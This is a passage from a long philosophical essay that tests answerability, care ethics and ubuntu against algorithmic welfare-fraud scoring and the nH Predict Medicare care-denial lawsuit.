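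People usually defend the old legal rule that a judge must hear both sides by saying that hearings prevent mistakes. That defence would weaken if a score became so accurate that hearings hardly ever changed the outcome, but the dialogical defence would still hold. Some people will see this as its greatest strength, while others will wonder why anyone should pay for hearings that don't change the decision.

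A more practical worry is that a chance to answer favours people who are good at answering. A fluent claimant with a friend at the advice centre will do better on the phone than someone who is afraid of officials or speaks little English. Levinas would presumably expect the agency to make itself answerable to such people, but this could require interpreters, home visits and much more than half an hour.

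### From philosophy to a test

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the lawyer and philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt (2019) argues that people learn to say "I" because others address them as "you", which lets them look back at themselves through others' eyes. Data can record only what a third person would see, a "her" or an "it". Hildebrandt claims that the same person can always be computed in several ways and can respond to each of them, so no single result is who that person really is. This does not imply that some hidden core of the self is safe from computers.

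Hildebrandt's remedy is "agonistic" machine learning, from the Greek word for a contest. Governments and companies that base decisions on machine learning would have to "explore and enable alternative ways of datafying and modelling" the same person or event. Hildebrandt adds a proposal by Hofman, Sharma and Watts that researchers who want to confirm a finding should first publicly register their design, including how they will process the data and measure success.

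A medical case shows why one model isn't enough. A program that predicted the risk from pneumonia was highly accurate on its data, but it counted asthma, chest pain and recent heart trouble as signs of low risk. Doctors saw at once that this was backwards. Hospitals routinely admit such patients, and fewer of them probably come to harm because they are treated.

A real system could pass or fail this test, at least in part, because outsiders can check whether the agency published its choice of label, data and measure of success beforehand. The agency could also train a second model that averages working hours over three months instead of counting weekly changes. If this model were just as accurate overall and gave Maureen 0.12, well under the threshold, her flag would have come from a choice about how to record shifts, and the agency would have a poor reason to stop her money. But Hildebrandt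 doesn't specify how many models are enough or what should happen when they disagree. Although she wants the people affected to have a hearing, an agency could register its design and build ten models without speaking to Maureen.

Hildebrandt also separates explaining a decision from justifying it. A court can't justify a ruling by reporting what the judge had for breakfast, even if breakfast explains it. In the same way, telling Maureen which features raised her score doesn't give her what she needs, which is a reason for the suspension that she could argue with.

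Smuha comes closer to a test of whether people can answer. She points out that we put one another into categories all day. Her mother, for example, is also a wife, a colleague, a reader and a Belgian. This does little harm as long as people can protest that a category is wrong or ask for another one. When software does the sorting, a person must know that it has classified her, then spot the error and perhaps prove it, and then find a human to explain it to. Even that won't help if the human just refers her back to the computer.

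An auditor could easily turn those obstacles into questions. Did the agency tell Maureen that software had picked out her claim? Did it give her enough information to find a mistake? Could she reach someone with the authority to overrule the score? Her agency fails on the first, since the letter mentioned the investigation but not the score. These questions are probably the most usable part of this literature, although Smuha doesn't offer them as a checklist and thinks ethical checklists treat only symptoms.

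One part of Smuha's case is out of date. She wrote in 2022 that a person affected by an AI system has no opportunity to reason with it, but an agency could now have a chatbot ask Maureen about her shifts and lift the flag if her account made sense. She might get a fairer hearing from the chatbot than from an official with a long queue, and the arrangement could do well on all three questions. For Bakhtin, it would still matter who had signed the decision.

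Pautasso would reject the chatbot outright. She writes about predictive justice, the use of algorithms to forecast or guide legal decisions, and distinguishes two senses of the Italian verb *rispondere*. To answer *for* something is to account for it under a rule, and a program can guarantee that its output follows the rules. To answer *to* someone is to take up their appeal, which she thinks no program can do. She illustrates the danger with a novel by Pierre Janot in which an artificial judge called Cujas tries a woman for damaging her own artificial arm. The arm is legally part of her body, and Cujas applies the law without asking what she meant by damaging it. Pautasso argues that a human judge can suspend a rule that no longer takes account of one person's suffering. Every judgment forces somebody into a general category, but a human judge can at least take responsibility for doing so.

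Pautasso's argument doesn't give us a usable test, because every program would fail by definition, however well it treated people, and it would be hard to show that any particular judge passed. Pautasso also compares machines as they are with judges at their best, but a judge who hears forty cases in a morning may answer to nobody.

A more modest requirement is that judges who see a score must be free to depart from it and must give their own reasons. A court could check how often they depart from it. If they followed the score in all of a thousand cases, they would probably not be free in practice, but a high rate of departures wouldn't prove that they had listened to anyone.

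## Care ethics and the distance between decision-maker and person

An official could listen to everything Maureen had to say, give his own reasons for stopping her payments, and still leave her unable to pay the rent. Care ethicists think morality centres on noticing and meeting the needs of particular people who depend on one another. They would want to know why nobody at the agency asked her in six weeks what she was living on.

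### Gilligan, Noddings and Tronto

The psychologist Carol Gilligan started the debate with *In a Different Voice* (1982). Her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg had followed 84 boys for twenty years and ranked moral reasoning in six stages, with impartial principles of justice at the top. Women who took his tests often seemed to stop at the third stage, where being good means helping and pleasing other people.

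Gilligan compared how two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, answered one of Kohlberg's puzzles, about whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than property. Amy looked for another way, such as a loan or a talk with the chemist, and worried about who would look after the wife if Heinz went to prison. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scheme, but Gilligan thought she was working on a different problem. While Jake was deciding whose claim should win, Amy was trying to find a way for all three people to get through this without anybody being abandoned. Gilligan called these the voices of justice and of care. She heard the voice of care mostly from women, but she defined it by its theme and not by the speaker's sex.

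In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher Nel Noddings describes a relation between a "one-caring" and a "cared-for". The one-caring takes in what the other person is going through and starts to be moved by that person's aims. The relation is complete only when the cared-for recognises the care and responds to it. If a nurse does everything correctly but the patient feels treated like an object, the relation is incomplete. No official could give 2,000 claimants the kind of attention Noddings describes.

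The political scientist Joan Tronto's version of care ethics suits institutions better, because different people can do different parts of the work of caring. Her *Moral Boundaries* (1993) divides care into four phases and pairs each with a virtue. The questions in the last column apply them to classifiers.

| Phase | Virtue | Question about a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | Does anyone look for the needs of the people it scores? |
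| Taking care of: accepting that one must see to it | Responsibility | Who has to act if a decision leaves someone in need? |
| Care-giving: doing the work | Competence | Do staff have the skill, time and money to meet the need? |
| Care-receiving: the person's reaction | Responsiveness | Does anyone find out how the decision affected the person, and change course? |

Maureen's agency does badly by the standards of care ethics. It trained its program to look for overpayment, so overpayment is all the program can find. Her file lists her rent and her hours, and anyone could use them to work out how long she would last without her payments, but nobody has that job. One team chose the label, a manager set the threshold, an automatic system sent the letter, and an investigator read the bank statements, so each person involved could truthfully say that her rent was someone else's responsibility.

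Competence is on the list because well-meant help can still fail. A hardship fund that takes eight weeks to approve a grant would not have helped Maureen. As for responsiveness, the agency learns only part of what happened. When it next trains the program, the data will list Maureen as "correctly paid" but won't include her rent arrears.

Even if the agency had overpaid Maureen, she would have had the same rent to pay. A care ethicist could therefore accept that the agency should recover its money and still object to how suddenly it stopped her payments.

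### Moral distance

Villegas-Galaviz's *Ethics of Care as Moral Grounding for AI* starts from the fact that organisations now use algorithms to make decisions that people used to make. She and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin have argued that this creates *moral distance*, a separation between an act and its effects that makes the effects harder to see, even for decent officials. The decider remains just as responsible for them.

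"Moral Distance, AI, and the Ethics of Care" distinguishes two kinds of distance. Proximity distance is a separation in space, time or culture, such as that between a team that builds a model and the people it scores in another country three years later. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, from long processes in which each person does a small part, and from attachment to rules. One of the paper's examples is Amazon, which used software to rate delivery drivers and dismissed some by automatic email. A human manager who had once driven the route might have known why a parcel was late, and would at least have had to speak to the driver.

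The argument is based partly on the work of the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who used Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to help explain how ordinary officials took part in the Holocaust. Milgram told volunteers to give a man electric shocks, which were fake. When the man was in another room and the volunteers could only hear him pounding on the wall, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. With the man in the same room, 16 of 40 did, and when volunteers had to hold his hand on the shock plate, 12 of 40 did.

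So distance made a large difference, although 12 people is still a lot. The evidence only partly applies to a benefits office, because Milgram's volunteers had an experimenter beside them telling them to go on. Nearness can also work against people. An investigator who met Maureen might hold her accent against her, and Villegas-Galaviz and Martin accept that distance can make decisions more impartial.

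Some of this distance predates software, since a clerk with index cards at head office never met Maureen either. But the clerk had to read her card before stopping her money, and might have wondered about it. If a score triggers the letter automatically, nobody has to read anything. The argument is most persuasive here, and it suggests an inexpensive remedy: having someone read the file with her rent in mind before the payments stop.

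### Care in the building of a model

By that stage the agency has already made most of the choices that put Maureen at risk. Joanne Gray and Alice Witt's *A feminist data ethics of care for machine learning* (2021) therefore applies care to the whole process of building a model. It calls for a wider range of people to take part in machine learning and for builders to examine how their own social position affects what they see. It also calls for transparency and accountability, a fair division of responsibility, and attention to human subjects at every stage.

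At the agency, the first stage would be choosing the problem. A team that had people like Maureen in mind might ask for a program that finds underpayments as well as overpayments, since underpayment hurts claimants more than overpayment hurts the state. When the team collected old records, it would ask why claimants thought they were giving the information, and why staff had checked so many people who rent from relatives. At the labelling stage, it would separate claimants' mistakes from the agency's.

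During training, the team would check which features most affect the program's output, and might find that irregular hours are a proxy for low-paid jobs. In testing, the team would count the weeks claimants went without income as well as the program's errors. Once the program was in use, a named person would follow what happened to flagged claimants and could switch the program off.

This is useful because it identifies ethical choices that engineers may see as only technical. Its weakness is that the aims have no order of priority, so a team can't tell when it has done enough or which aims to put first when money runs short. Builders can also do little about a bad purpose, since they could follow every step carefully for a client who mainly wanted a cheaper way to refuse people.

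### Predicting how much care people need

Care ethics ought to have the most to offer for systems that predict need itself. In an early case, Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home help disabled people should get from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. From 2016, an assessor instead asked a long list of questions, and a formula put each person in a band with a set number of hours. The formula followed fixed rules and had not learned from records, so it wasn't a classifier in the sense usually meant in this subject.

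Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that software had cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. It later turned out that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, an error that mostly lowered people's hours. The assessor had visited Dobbs at home, so there was no physical distance between them, but the assessor couldn't change the hours the software set.

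A more recent case involves nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Many Americans get Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, through private Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth's plans use naviHealth to manage patients' care after they leave the hospital, including stays in nursing facilities. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026), the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million other patients.

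UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists estimates of how far a patient will regain function, how much therapy and help they will need, how likely they are to return to hospital, where similar patients went afterwards, and how long the stay will last. Staff could easily mistake the last estimate for the time a patient needs. A forecast based on past stays reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may be less than they needed if insurers sent some of them home early.

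A care ethicist would approve of the company's account of how it uses nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, talk with patients and their families. They use the forecasts to arrange home help or safety equipment in time and to help set the date of the next review. Coordinators can approve more days, but only a doctor can refuse them. The company states that its doctors decide each case individually, without relying on the tool.

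Patients and their families give a different account. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined he was done, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's forecast. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

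For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. No doctor could predict an old man's recovery that closely. If managers applied the target to a coordinator's average, each patient who stayed longer would have to be balanced by another who left early. Either way, a coordinator who noticed that someone needed another week would have had a personal reason to ignore it.

Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* quotes an April 2022 instruction from naviHealth to its customer service staff: "Do NOT guide providers or give providers answers to the questions." By December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a working group on whether machine learning could predict which cases patients were likely to appeal and win. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad refusals early, or to identify the ones patients were unlikely to overturn.

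Most critics cite the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) as evidence that the tool increased refusals. According to Healthcare Dive, the report found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, and its refusal rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold. The rise coincided with the use of nH Predict, but that doesn't show that the tool caused it. The figures cover requests for approval before a stay, while Lokken lost his coverage during his. The overall rate also includes rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool.

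The widely repeated "90% error rate" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The lawsuit it comes from alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, out of 10,000 refusals, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so we can't tell whether many or few of them were bad. Later official figures also point to a problem. According to Puresource News, the health department's Inspector General found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing home refusals when patients appealed.

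For care ethics, the low number of appeals is as worrying as the high number of reversals. In Tronto's account, attentiveness is the carer's job, but an insurer that relies on appeals to find its mistakes leaves that job to people who have just come out of hospital, some of them confused or in pain.

The families sued in November 2023, and the case is still open. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) explains that these depend on whether the insurer kept to its statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The March order made the company produce documents on how the tool works and what it was for, but not its source code or data. It did not rule on whether the company used the tool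 to decide coverage. The public may learn little from the documents because they won't be publicly available, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance that didn't provide the review it promised. In its amended defence, UnitedHealth wants to answer with the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a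 regulator has approved.

The court may decide who refused Lokken's care and what his insurance was worth, but it won't decide whether he needed more days of care, which would be the main question for a care ethicist.

### Partiality, paternalism and uneven officials

In 1984, Noddings denied that she was obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete the relation with them without abandoning people she was already bound to care for. Her conclusion shocked many readers. *Ética del cuidado y nuestras obligaciones morales con los geográficamente distantes* (Alegría, 2025) takes up the worry that Kantian and utilitarian ethics, being impartial, seem better suited than care ethics to explaining what we owe to people far away. The same problem arises inside an office. If an official spends four hours sorting out Maureen's shifts, seven other flagged claimants miss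 a half-hour call.

Noddings later separated caring *for* someone from caring *about* people one will never meet, and said the second should support institutions in which others can give care. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already suggested a better reply in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985): we have special duties to people because they are vulnerable to what we do, and nearness matters only because the people near us are often vulnerable in this way. By this test the agency has a special duty to Maureen even if no official has met her, since it can leave her without an income. But it also has such a duty to the other 1,999 claimants, and their vulnerability doesn't determine how the official should divide the day. Tronto herself counted parochialism among the dangers of care and thought it needed a theory of justice beside it. That seems right, because an agency can use care to identify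 which needs its rules must take into account, but it can't rank all the claims by care alone.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. The agency could notice that Maureen gave up shifts to take her sister to hospital only if it knew about the sister's appointments. A classifier built to attend to people's circumstances would need at least as much data as one built to flag suspicious claims, and the fraud team would want that data too. Likewise, when a naviHealth coordinator asks whether a daughter can help at home, the answer could be used to make the discharge safer or to justify ending the stay. Disabled campaigners for independent living have long complained about care in which professionals decide when disabled people get up and go to bed, and they want to direct their own help.

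Tronto's fourth phase of care requires carers to find out how the person receives their care instead of assuming they know best. This works fairly well between friends, but less well when the carer is an agency that controls the person's income, because frightened people may say thank you for care that isn't helping them. To get honest answers, the agency would have to let claimants decline help without losing money, and keep what they say about hardship away from fraud investigators. These protections are rights, and care ethics is safer with them.

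Defenders of automation can also point out that caseworkers don't give everyone equal care. One nurse might give a likeable patient ten extra hours, while another, who is tired, gives the next patient none. Puresource News reports that insurers' refusal rates for long-term acute care and inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 8% to 80%. That range can't be due to nH Predict if, as UnitedHealth says, naviHealth doesn't use it for those services. Other software or differences between patients may account for some of the range, but some patients would probably have done better under a consistent rule.

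Consistency is also dangerous, because a mistake in a rule affects everybody the rule covers. The Arkansas error lowered hours of care for hundreds of people. But once somebody finds the fault, a state can correct a formula much faster than it can correct the judgment of two thousand nurses.

A sensible compromise would be for a rule to set a minimum that staff can raise but never lower. UnitedHealth describes something similar when it says that coordinators may approve care but not refuse it. This arrangement protects patients only if staff aren't penalized for using their discretion. The lawsuit may establish whether naviHealth's coordinators were, since the March order also covers their performance evaluations, pay and discipline, going back to November 2017.

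## Ubuntu and personhood through community

Maureen rents her room from her sister, so when the agency stopped Maureen's payments, her sister went without the rent. An auditor comparing error rates would count Maureen as one false positive and leave her sister out, because her sister had made no claim. In Ubuntu, ties like theirs are part of what makes someone a person.

The tradition's best-known maxim is the Zulu *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". It combines a fact with an ideal. Children learn from others to talk and to think of themselves as somebody. As they grow up, they become better or worse *as persons* through how they treat people. *Research summary* (Wright, 2020), a digest of work by the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi, gives the phrase *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person", for someone who has harmed the community. People who use it know that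 the offender is still human.

Birhane borrows "I am because we are" from the Kenyan philosopher Mbiti, whose *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969) continues the line with "and since we are, therefore I am". Mbiti was describing societies in which whatever happens to one member happens to the whole group.

### Menkiti and Gyekye on earning personhood

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti took the ideal literally. In *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), he argued that newborn babies are human but aren't yet persons. In his view, people earn personhood over a lifetime by taking on duties to others, and some never do. He thought this explained why we can easily call an eighteen-year-old a mathematical giant but hardly a moral one. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, Segun (2024) says Menkiti later wrote that without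 other people there would be no grounds for conferring personhood on anybody.

But a community that confers personhood can presumably withhold it too. A woman whose neighbours suspect her of benefit fraud might then have a weaker claim to decent treatment, and a fraud score would only speed up what they already do. Menkiti could reply that elders judge a person they have known for years, whereas the agency judges Maureen by the files of strangers. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help a newcomer whom nobody knows.

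Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, thought Menkiti had given the community too much power. In *Tradition and Modernity* (1997), he argued that communities only partly make people who they are. People also have reason and a moral sense, which they can use to question and even reject their community's practices. So they keep some rights against the community, although Gyekye also expected them to do a great deal for the common good.

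Menkiti and Gyekye may partly mean different things by "person". For Menkiti, personhood is a moral achievement, while Gyekye also wants to secure a standing that people have before they achieve anything. Both could exist, but only that prior standing protects someone whose community has turned against her.

### Metz on identity and solidarity

Thaddeus Metz also gives everyone such a standing, but bases it on the capacity to relate to others. In his view, a communal relationship has two parts. People *identify* with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and cooperate on shared ends. They show *solidarity* when they sympathise with one another and help for the other's sake. Either can exist without the other. Officials may work together towards a target while caring nothing for one another, and an anonymous donor may help people without identifying with them.

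The opposite of identity is division, in which people think in terms of "us and them" and get in the way of each other's goals. The opposite of solidarity is ill will. In the version that Segun quotes, an act is right if it prizes people "in virtue of their natural capacity to relate harmoniously" and wrong otherwise, especially if it prizes division and ill will.

Because the theory appeals to a capacity for communal relationship, it protects a hermit as well as a popular neighbour. Someone can also take part in such a relationship when others identify with them and show them solidarity, as a baby does. Segun thinks care robots might qualify in this way, but that seems doubtful, since we can help something for its own sake only if things can go well or badly for it.

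Segun contrasts this theory with a version of African ethics in which communal relations are a means to realising oneself. On that version, an official has reason to treat Maureen well because doing so will make him a fuller person. This is rather the wrong reason, and Metz instead bases the official's reason on Maureen herself.

Metz also requires people to *respect* the capacity for community, which is different from producing as much community as possible. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes applying to AI a rule from clinical ethics that lets people breach an ethical principle if doing so will probably enhance communal relationships. Suppose a town grew friendlier because its residents united in suspecting the office cleaners. That rule might permit the suspicion, but Metz's theory wouldn't, because the cleaners also have the capacity for community.

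Metz supports the theory by pointing to practices it would explain. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists several, including talking until everyone agrees, harvesting one another's fields, and punishing offenders in ways that reconcile them with others. Talking until everyone agrees avoids dividing people into a winning majority and a losing minority. On this theory, lying is wrong because a liar gets someone to serve an end they haven't agreed to share. Metz allows unfriendly treatment of people who have themselves been unfriendly, as far as needed to stop them or protect their victims.

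Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, accuses Metz of inconsistency. Metz leaves African metaphysics out of his theory because he denies that moral conclusions follow from premises about what exists, yet he derives people's moral status from a capacity they have. He could answer that his premise, that this capacity deserves respect, is already a moral one. But someone who bases ethics on ancestors or a life force could give the same answer, and Metz would then need another reason for leaving these out.

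### The fraud score as a breach of community

Maureen and the agency could share the goal of a fund that pays the right people the right amount. She may well need it again next year. An agency that identified with her would tell her what looked odd about her hours and ask her to help sort it out. Instead, the agency told her only that she was under investigation, which divided officials from claimants. It also failed to show solidarity when it stopped her income without finding out how she would manage.

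Officials don't have to be fond of claimants, and on Metz's theory they may act against someone who has lied to take money from the fund. But Maureen's score doesn't show that she lied, or even that the agency overpaid her. The agency treated her as someone who had betrayed trust because her file resembled the files of people it had overpaid. So on Metz's theory the suspension was wrong, though scoring her file and making a polite inquiry would be acceptable.

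If the inquiry found that she owed £240 through a mistake, the theory would favour repayment in instalments she could afford. If she had lied, she would have to admit it and pay the money back, but the aim would still be to restore her to good standing.

The theory also applies to what the program learned, because the agency is in effect counting communal relationships as signs of fraud. Renting from her sister and swapping shifts to take her to hospital probably both raised Maureen's score. She could lower it by renting from a stranger and letting her sister take the bus to hospital.

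This may be the most useful thing ubuntu adds to the case. A hearing might clear Maureen but still leave the next claimant who lives with family under the same suspicion. Dropping the feature could reduce accuracy somewhat, because relatives seldom write their arrangements down and might in fact make more mistakes. The agency could then prevent those mistakes by asking about the arrangements when people apply.

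### Why Metz rejects maximising utility

Metz makes his best-known argument about AI in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He argues against utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being. Metz thinks utilitarianism appeals to programmers because it is impartial and seems easy to put into numbers. He gives four objections, each based on a value common in sub-Saharan thought rather than on his own theory.

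The first is human dignity. Suppose a self-driving car is carrying two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Killing one to save two would maximise well-being, but Metz thinks it would violate the pedestrian's right to life. Utilitarians often answer such cases by pointing to side effects like a loss of public trust. In a similar case, where a sheriff could frame an innocent man to calm a mob, Metz replies by supposing that nobody would find out.

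The second objection is that a weapon programmed to maximise utility could violate the rights of groups. If foreign powers enslaved a small African people to mine minerals, and enough consumers benefited, the weapon would support the enslavers.

The third objection is that people should put family first. A household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier. The last objection is that utilitarianism forbids some self-sacrifice. A hungry mother may surely give her food to her son, even if it would benefit her slightly more than him.

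Metz says that the dignity objection holds no matter what gives people their dignity. He also accepts that Kantians, who base ethics on respect for rational agents, can agree with the first and last objections. The other two may count against Kantians as well, if the rights of groups don't reduce to the dignity of their members and if duties to family don't come from promises or shared benefits.

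For the fraud score, the dignity objection matters most, because it rules out choosing the threshold only by which one gives the best total result. "Family first" would be a bad rule for officials if it led them to approve their cousins' claims without proper checks, and Metz calls it unjust to use public jobs and money to benefit relatives. But the same value supports Maureen's complaint that the agency penalised her for helping her sister.

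### Mhlambi on automated decisions

Mhlambi's 2020 paper *From Rationality to Relationality* criticises the concept of personhood underlying automated decision systems. Western thinkers have long treated rationality as the mark of a person, while denying full personhood to women and colonised peoples. Mhlambi argues that this concept shaped markets, states and social hierarchies, which shape the data that AI learns from. People also tend to see machines as rational, and so overlook how uncritically machines copy the discrimination in their data.

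On the ubuntu view, a system can therefore violate someone's personhood by damaging the relations through which they are a person. Wright lists several harms from Mhlambi's account. Surveillance takes away people's privacy, and analysis reduces them to data points and cuts them off from their communities, as in predictive policing. Biased systems further marginalise some communities. Companies also practise "data colonialism", gathering data in the name of progress much as colonisers gathered other resources.

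*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) cites Mhlambi's complaint that designers exclude marginalised communities. Stanford HAI reports Mhlambi's view that people who depend on a few foreign companies find it almost impossible to determine their own futures.

A defender of the rational view of persons can say that women and colonised peoples were always rational and that those who excluded them were wrong, so the history of their exclusion doesn't refute the view. Whoever decides what counts as harmony can abuse a relational test in a similar way. In Wright's summary, people can lose personhood by harming social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and can regain it later. A government could use that idea against people it suspects of fraud.

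Mhlambi's account works better as a judgement on the people who run the system. On this account, an official who lets a neighbour lose their income because of a score becomes less of a person. Fairness metrics cover only harm to the people scored, so they miss this harm to the official. Segun also considers workers in poorer countries whom technology companies pay badly to label data. A classifier could have equal error rates and still depend on exploiting these workers.

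According to the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi accepts that seeking fairness and consensus will slow AI development. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue that AI ethics needs a relational idea of autonomy because the usual one misses harms tied to the legacy of colonialism.

### Gwagwa and colleagues on inclusion

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, propose keeping the usual principles of AI ethics and using ubuntu to apply them. Guidelines from around the world share terms such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but differ on what they mean and how to act on them. Gwagwa and colleagues argue that ubuntu can supply the virtues, procedures and desired consequences that are missing.

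The virtues include generosity, compassion and hospitality. The procedural aim is for Africans to be able to say whether and on what terms they will take part in developing AI. The intended consequence is that Africans, who have supplied cobalt for the hardware and data for the algorithms, share in AI's benefits.

They also describe three groups whom datasets serve badly. The "uncounted" appear in no database, the "unaccounted" appear only in part, and the "discounted" appear but have too little money to interest anyone. A homeless man who has never claimed benefits is uncounted. The agency can't misclassify him, so no error rate reflects his exclusion. On this account, the agency's first duty might be to find him, and adjusting the threshold wouldn't do that.

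However, virtues, procedures and consequences can conflict. If the agency spent two years consulting everyone about a program to find underpayments, claimants would remain underpaid in the meantime, so somebody would have to decide how long the consultation should last.

### Ubuntu in health care

Amugongo, Bidwell and Corrigan applied ubuntu to medical AI in *Invigorating Ubuntu Ethics in AI for healthcare* (2023), with the aim of more equitable care. Their paper is one of 63 works that Eke, Nkwo and colleagues reviewed in *Whose responsibility?* (2026) to see how African scholars have challenged global ideas of responsible AI. If equity is the aim, a program that reads scans would be a poor tool if it improved the average diagnosis but widened the gap between city patients and villagers who rarely get a scan.

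In health research, ubuntu offers a different reason for respecting a participant's autonomy. According to *The Ubuntu Way*, Western ethics usually bases that respect on the individual's ability to choose rationally, whereas African thought often bases it on the person's membership in a community. On the communal view, researchers would have obligations to the community as well as to the participant.

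*Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* (Ferlito, Segers and colleagues, 2024) applies ubuntu to cases where AI contributes to harm and it is unclear who should answer for it. It proposes a collective, forward-looking responsibility, in which the main task is to change what led to the harm. This could get a faulty tool repaired sooner than a search for one culprit. But a company might welcome a theory that makes everybody responsible, so patients would still need somebody to hold to account for harm already done.

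Mussie (2026) gives the fullest recent analysis in *Beyond the Algorithm*, which concerns software that helps clinicians in Africa diagnose, treat and refer patients. Mussie imagines a program that ranks rural patients for referral to a distant hospital. It gives an elderly widow low priority because her medical risk is moderate. Her clinician knows that her only caregiver is free now, that her family would have to agree on the journey and find the money, and that she may never get there if she waits.

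Ubuntu changes what the clinician has to consider in this case. The program ranks patients by how ill they are, but the widow's chance of treatment also depends on other people. If a programmer added fields for caregivers and transport, the program might rank her correctly. But moving her up would move someone else down, perhaps a sicker patient with a family of their own, and the relational view doesn't settle which of them should go first.

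Mussie worries more broadly about *relational displacement*. A clinician stays formally in charge, but authority shifts to the software because busy staff come to trust its recommendations over what they know about the patient. The clinician is still answerable for the result, while the company that designed the software may be on another continent.

Mussie therefore proposes a *relational impact assessment* alongside the usual tests of accuracy, safety and rights. Assessors would look at whether patients feel heard, how often clinicians override the software, and whether the people with authority over a decision are also accountable for it. They would repeat the assessment as habits change. Mussie doesn't want it turned into a score. That makes sense for trust, which is hard to measure, but without a score a hospital could describe its relationships as good without changing anything. Publishing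 the override rate would give outsiders at least one figure to check.

### Clarity and African diversity

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that ubuntu can guide AI at all. Writers describe ubuntu as a worldview, an ideology or an ethic, and the values they list, such as solidarity and harmony, are themselves vague. Yilma asks how a developer is supposed to turn "a person is a person through others" into a design.

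This is a fair criticism of the maxim, but Metz's theory is more precise. The agency could apply it by dropping a feature that penalises people for living with relatives, or by asking claimants about a discrepancy before stopping their money. The agency would then be following one philosopher's theory, though, and could not claim the authority of a whole tradition.

Yilma also doubts that ubuntu is an ethic for all of Africa. Among the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, only Benin's echoes ubuntu, by listing concepts such as peace and solidarity without using the word. Even South Africa's current constitution doesn't mention ubuntu, though the interim constitution of 1993 did. Yilma cites research which found that ubuntu played no significant role in the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, although defenders of ubuntu often present the commission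 as an example of it in practice.

Yilma used a small sample of five strategies out of 55 countries, chosen because they were available in English. Two are from Egypt and Mauritius, where few people would expect to find ubuntu. A moral view can also be true even if governments neglect it. Metz rejects relativism and draws on African traditions because he thinks any long-standing tradition probably contains some insight. Yilma's evidence counts more strongly against the claim that adopting ubuntu would give Africans as a whole a voice in AI ethics.

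A related danger is treating African thought as one thing. De Vries, Giubilini and colleagues (2024), in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, complain that scholars present ubuntu as settled and universally African, and so overlook its African critics and other African theories. They recommend, among other alternatives, the anthropologist Francis Nyamnjoh's account of people as always incomplete and in need of others. The dispute between Menkiti and Gyekye is already a reason not to speak of *the* African view. Eke and colleagues hope that several traditions can coexist in AI ethics without Africa or anywhere else becoming its new centre.

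### What ubuntu alters

In *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a University of Cape Town blog post, Anye Nyamnjoh describes a common pattern in writing on ubuntu and AI. Authors list familiar problems such as bias and privacy, introduce ubuntu as a communal alternative, and then praise care and solidarity without showing how any judgement or institution would change.

The complaint applies to much of this literature, and partly to the cases above. A care ethicist would also have worried about Maureen's rent and the widow's journey, and Mussie acknowledges that feminist ethics and bioethics already had relational ideas of the person. Ubuntu makes a clearer difference when the agency treats family ties as suspicious, or when someone asks how running such a system affects the official's character.

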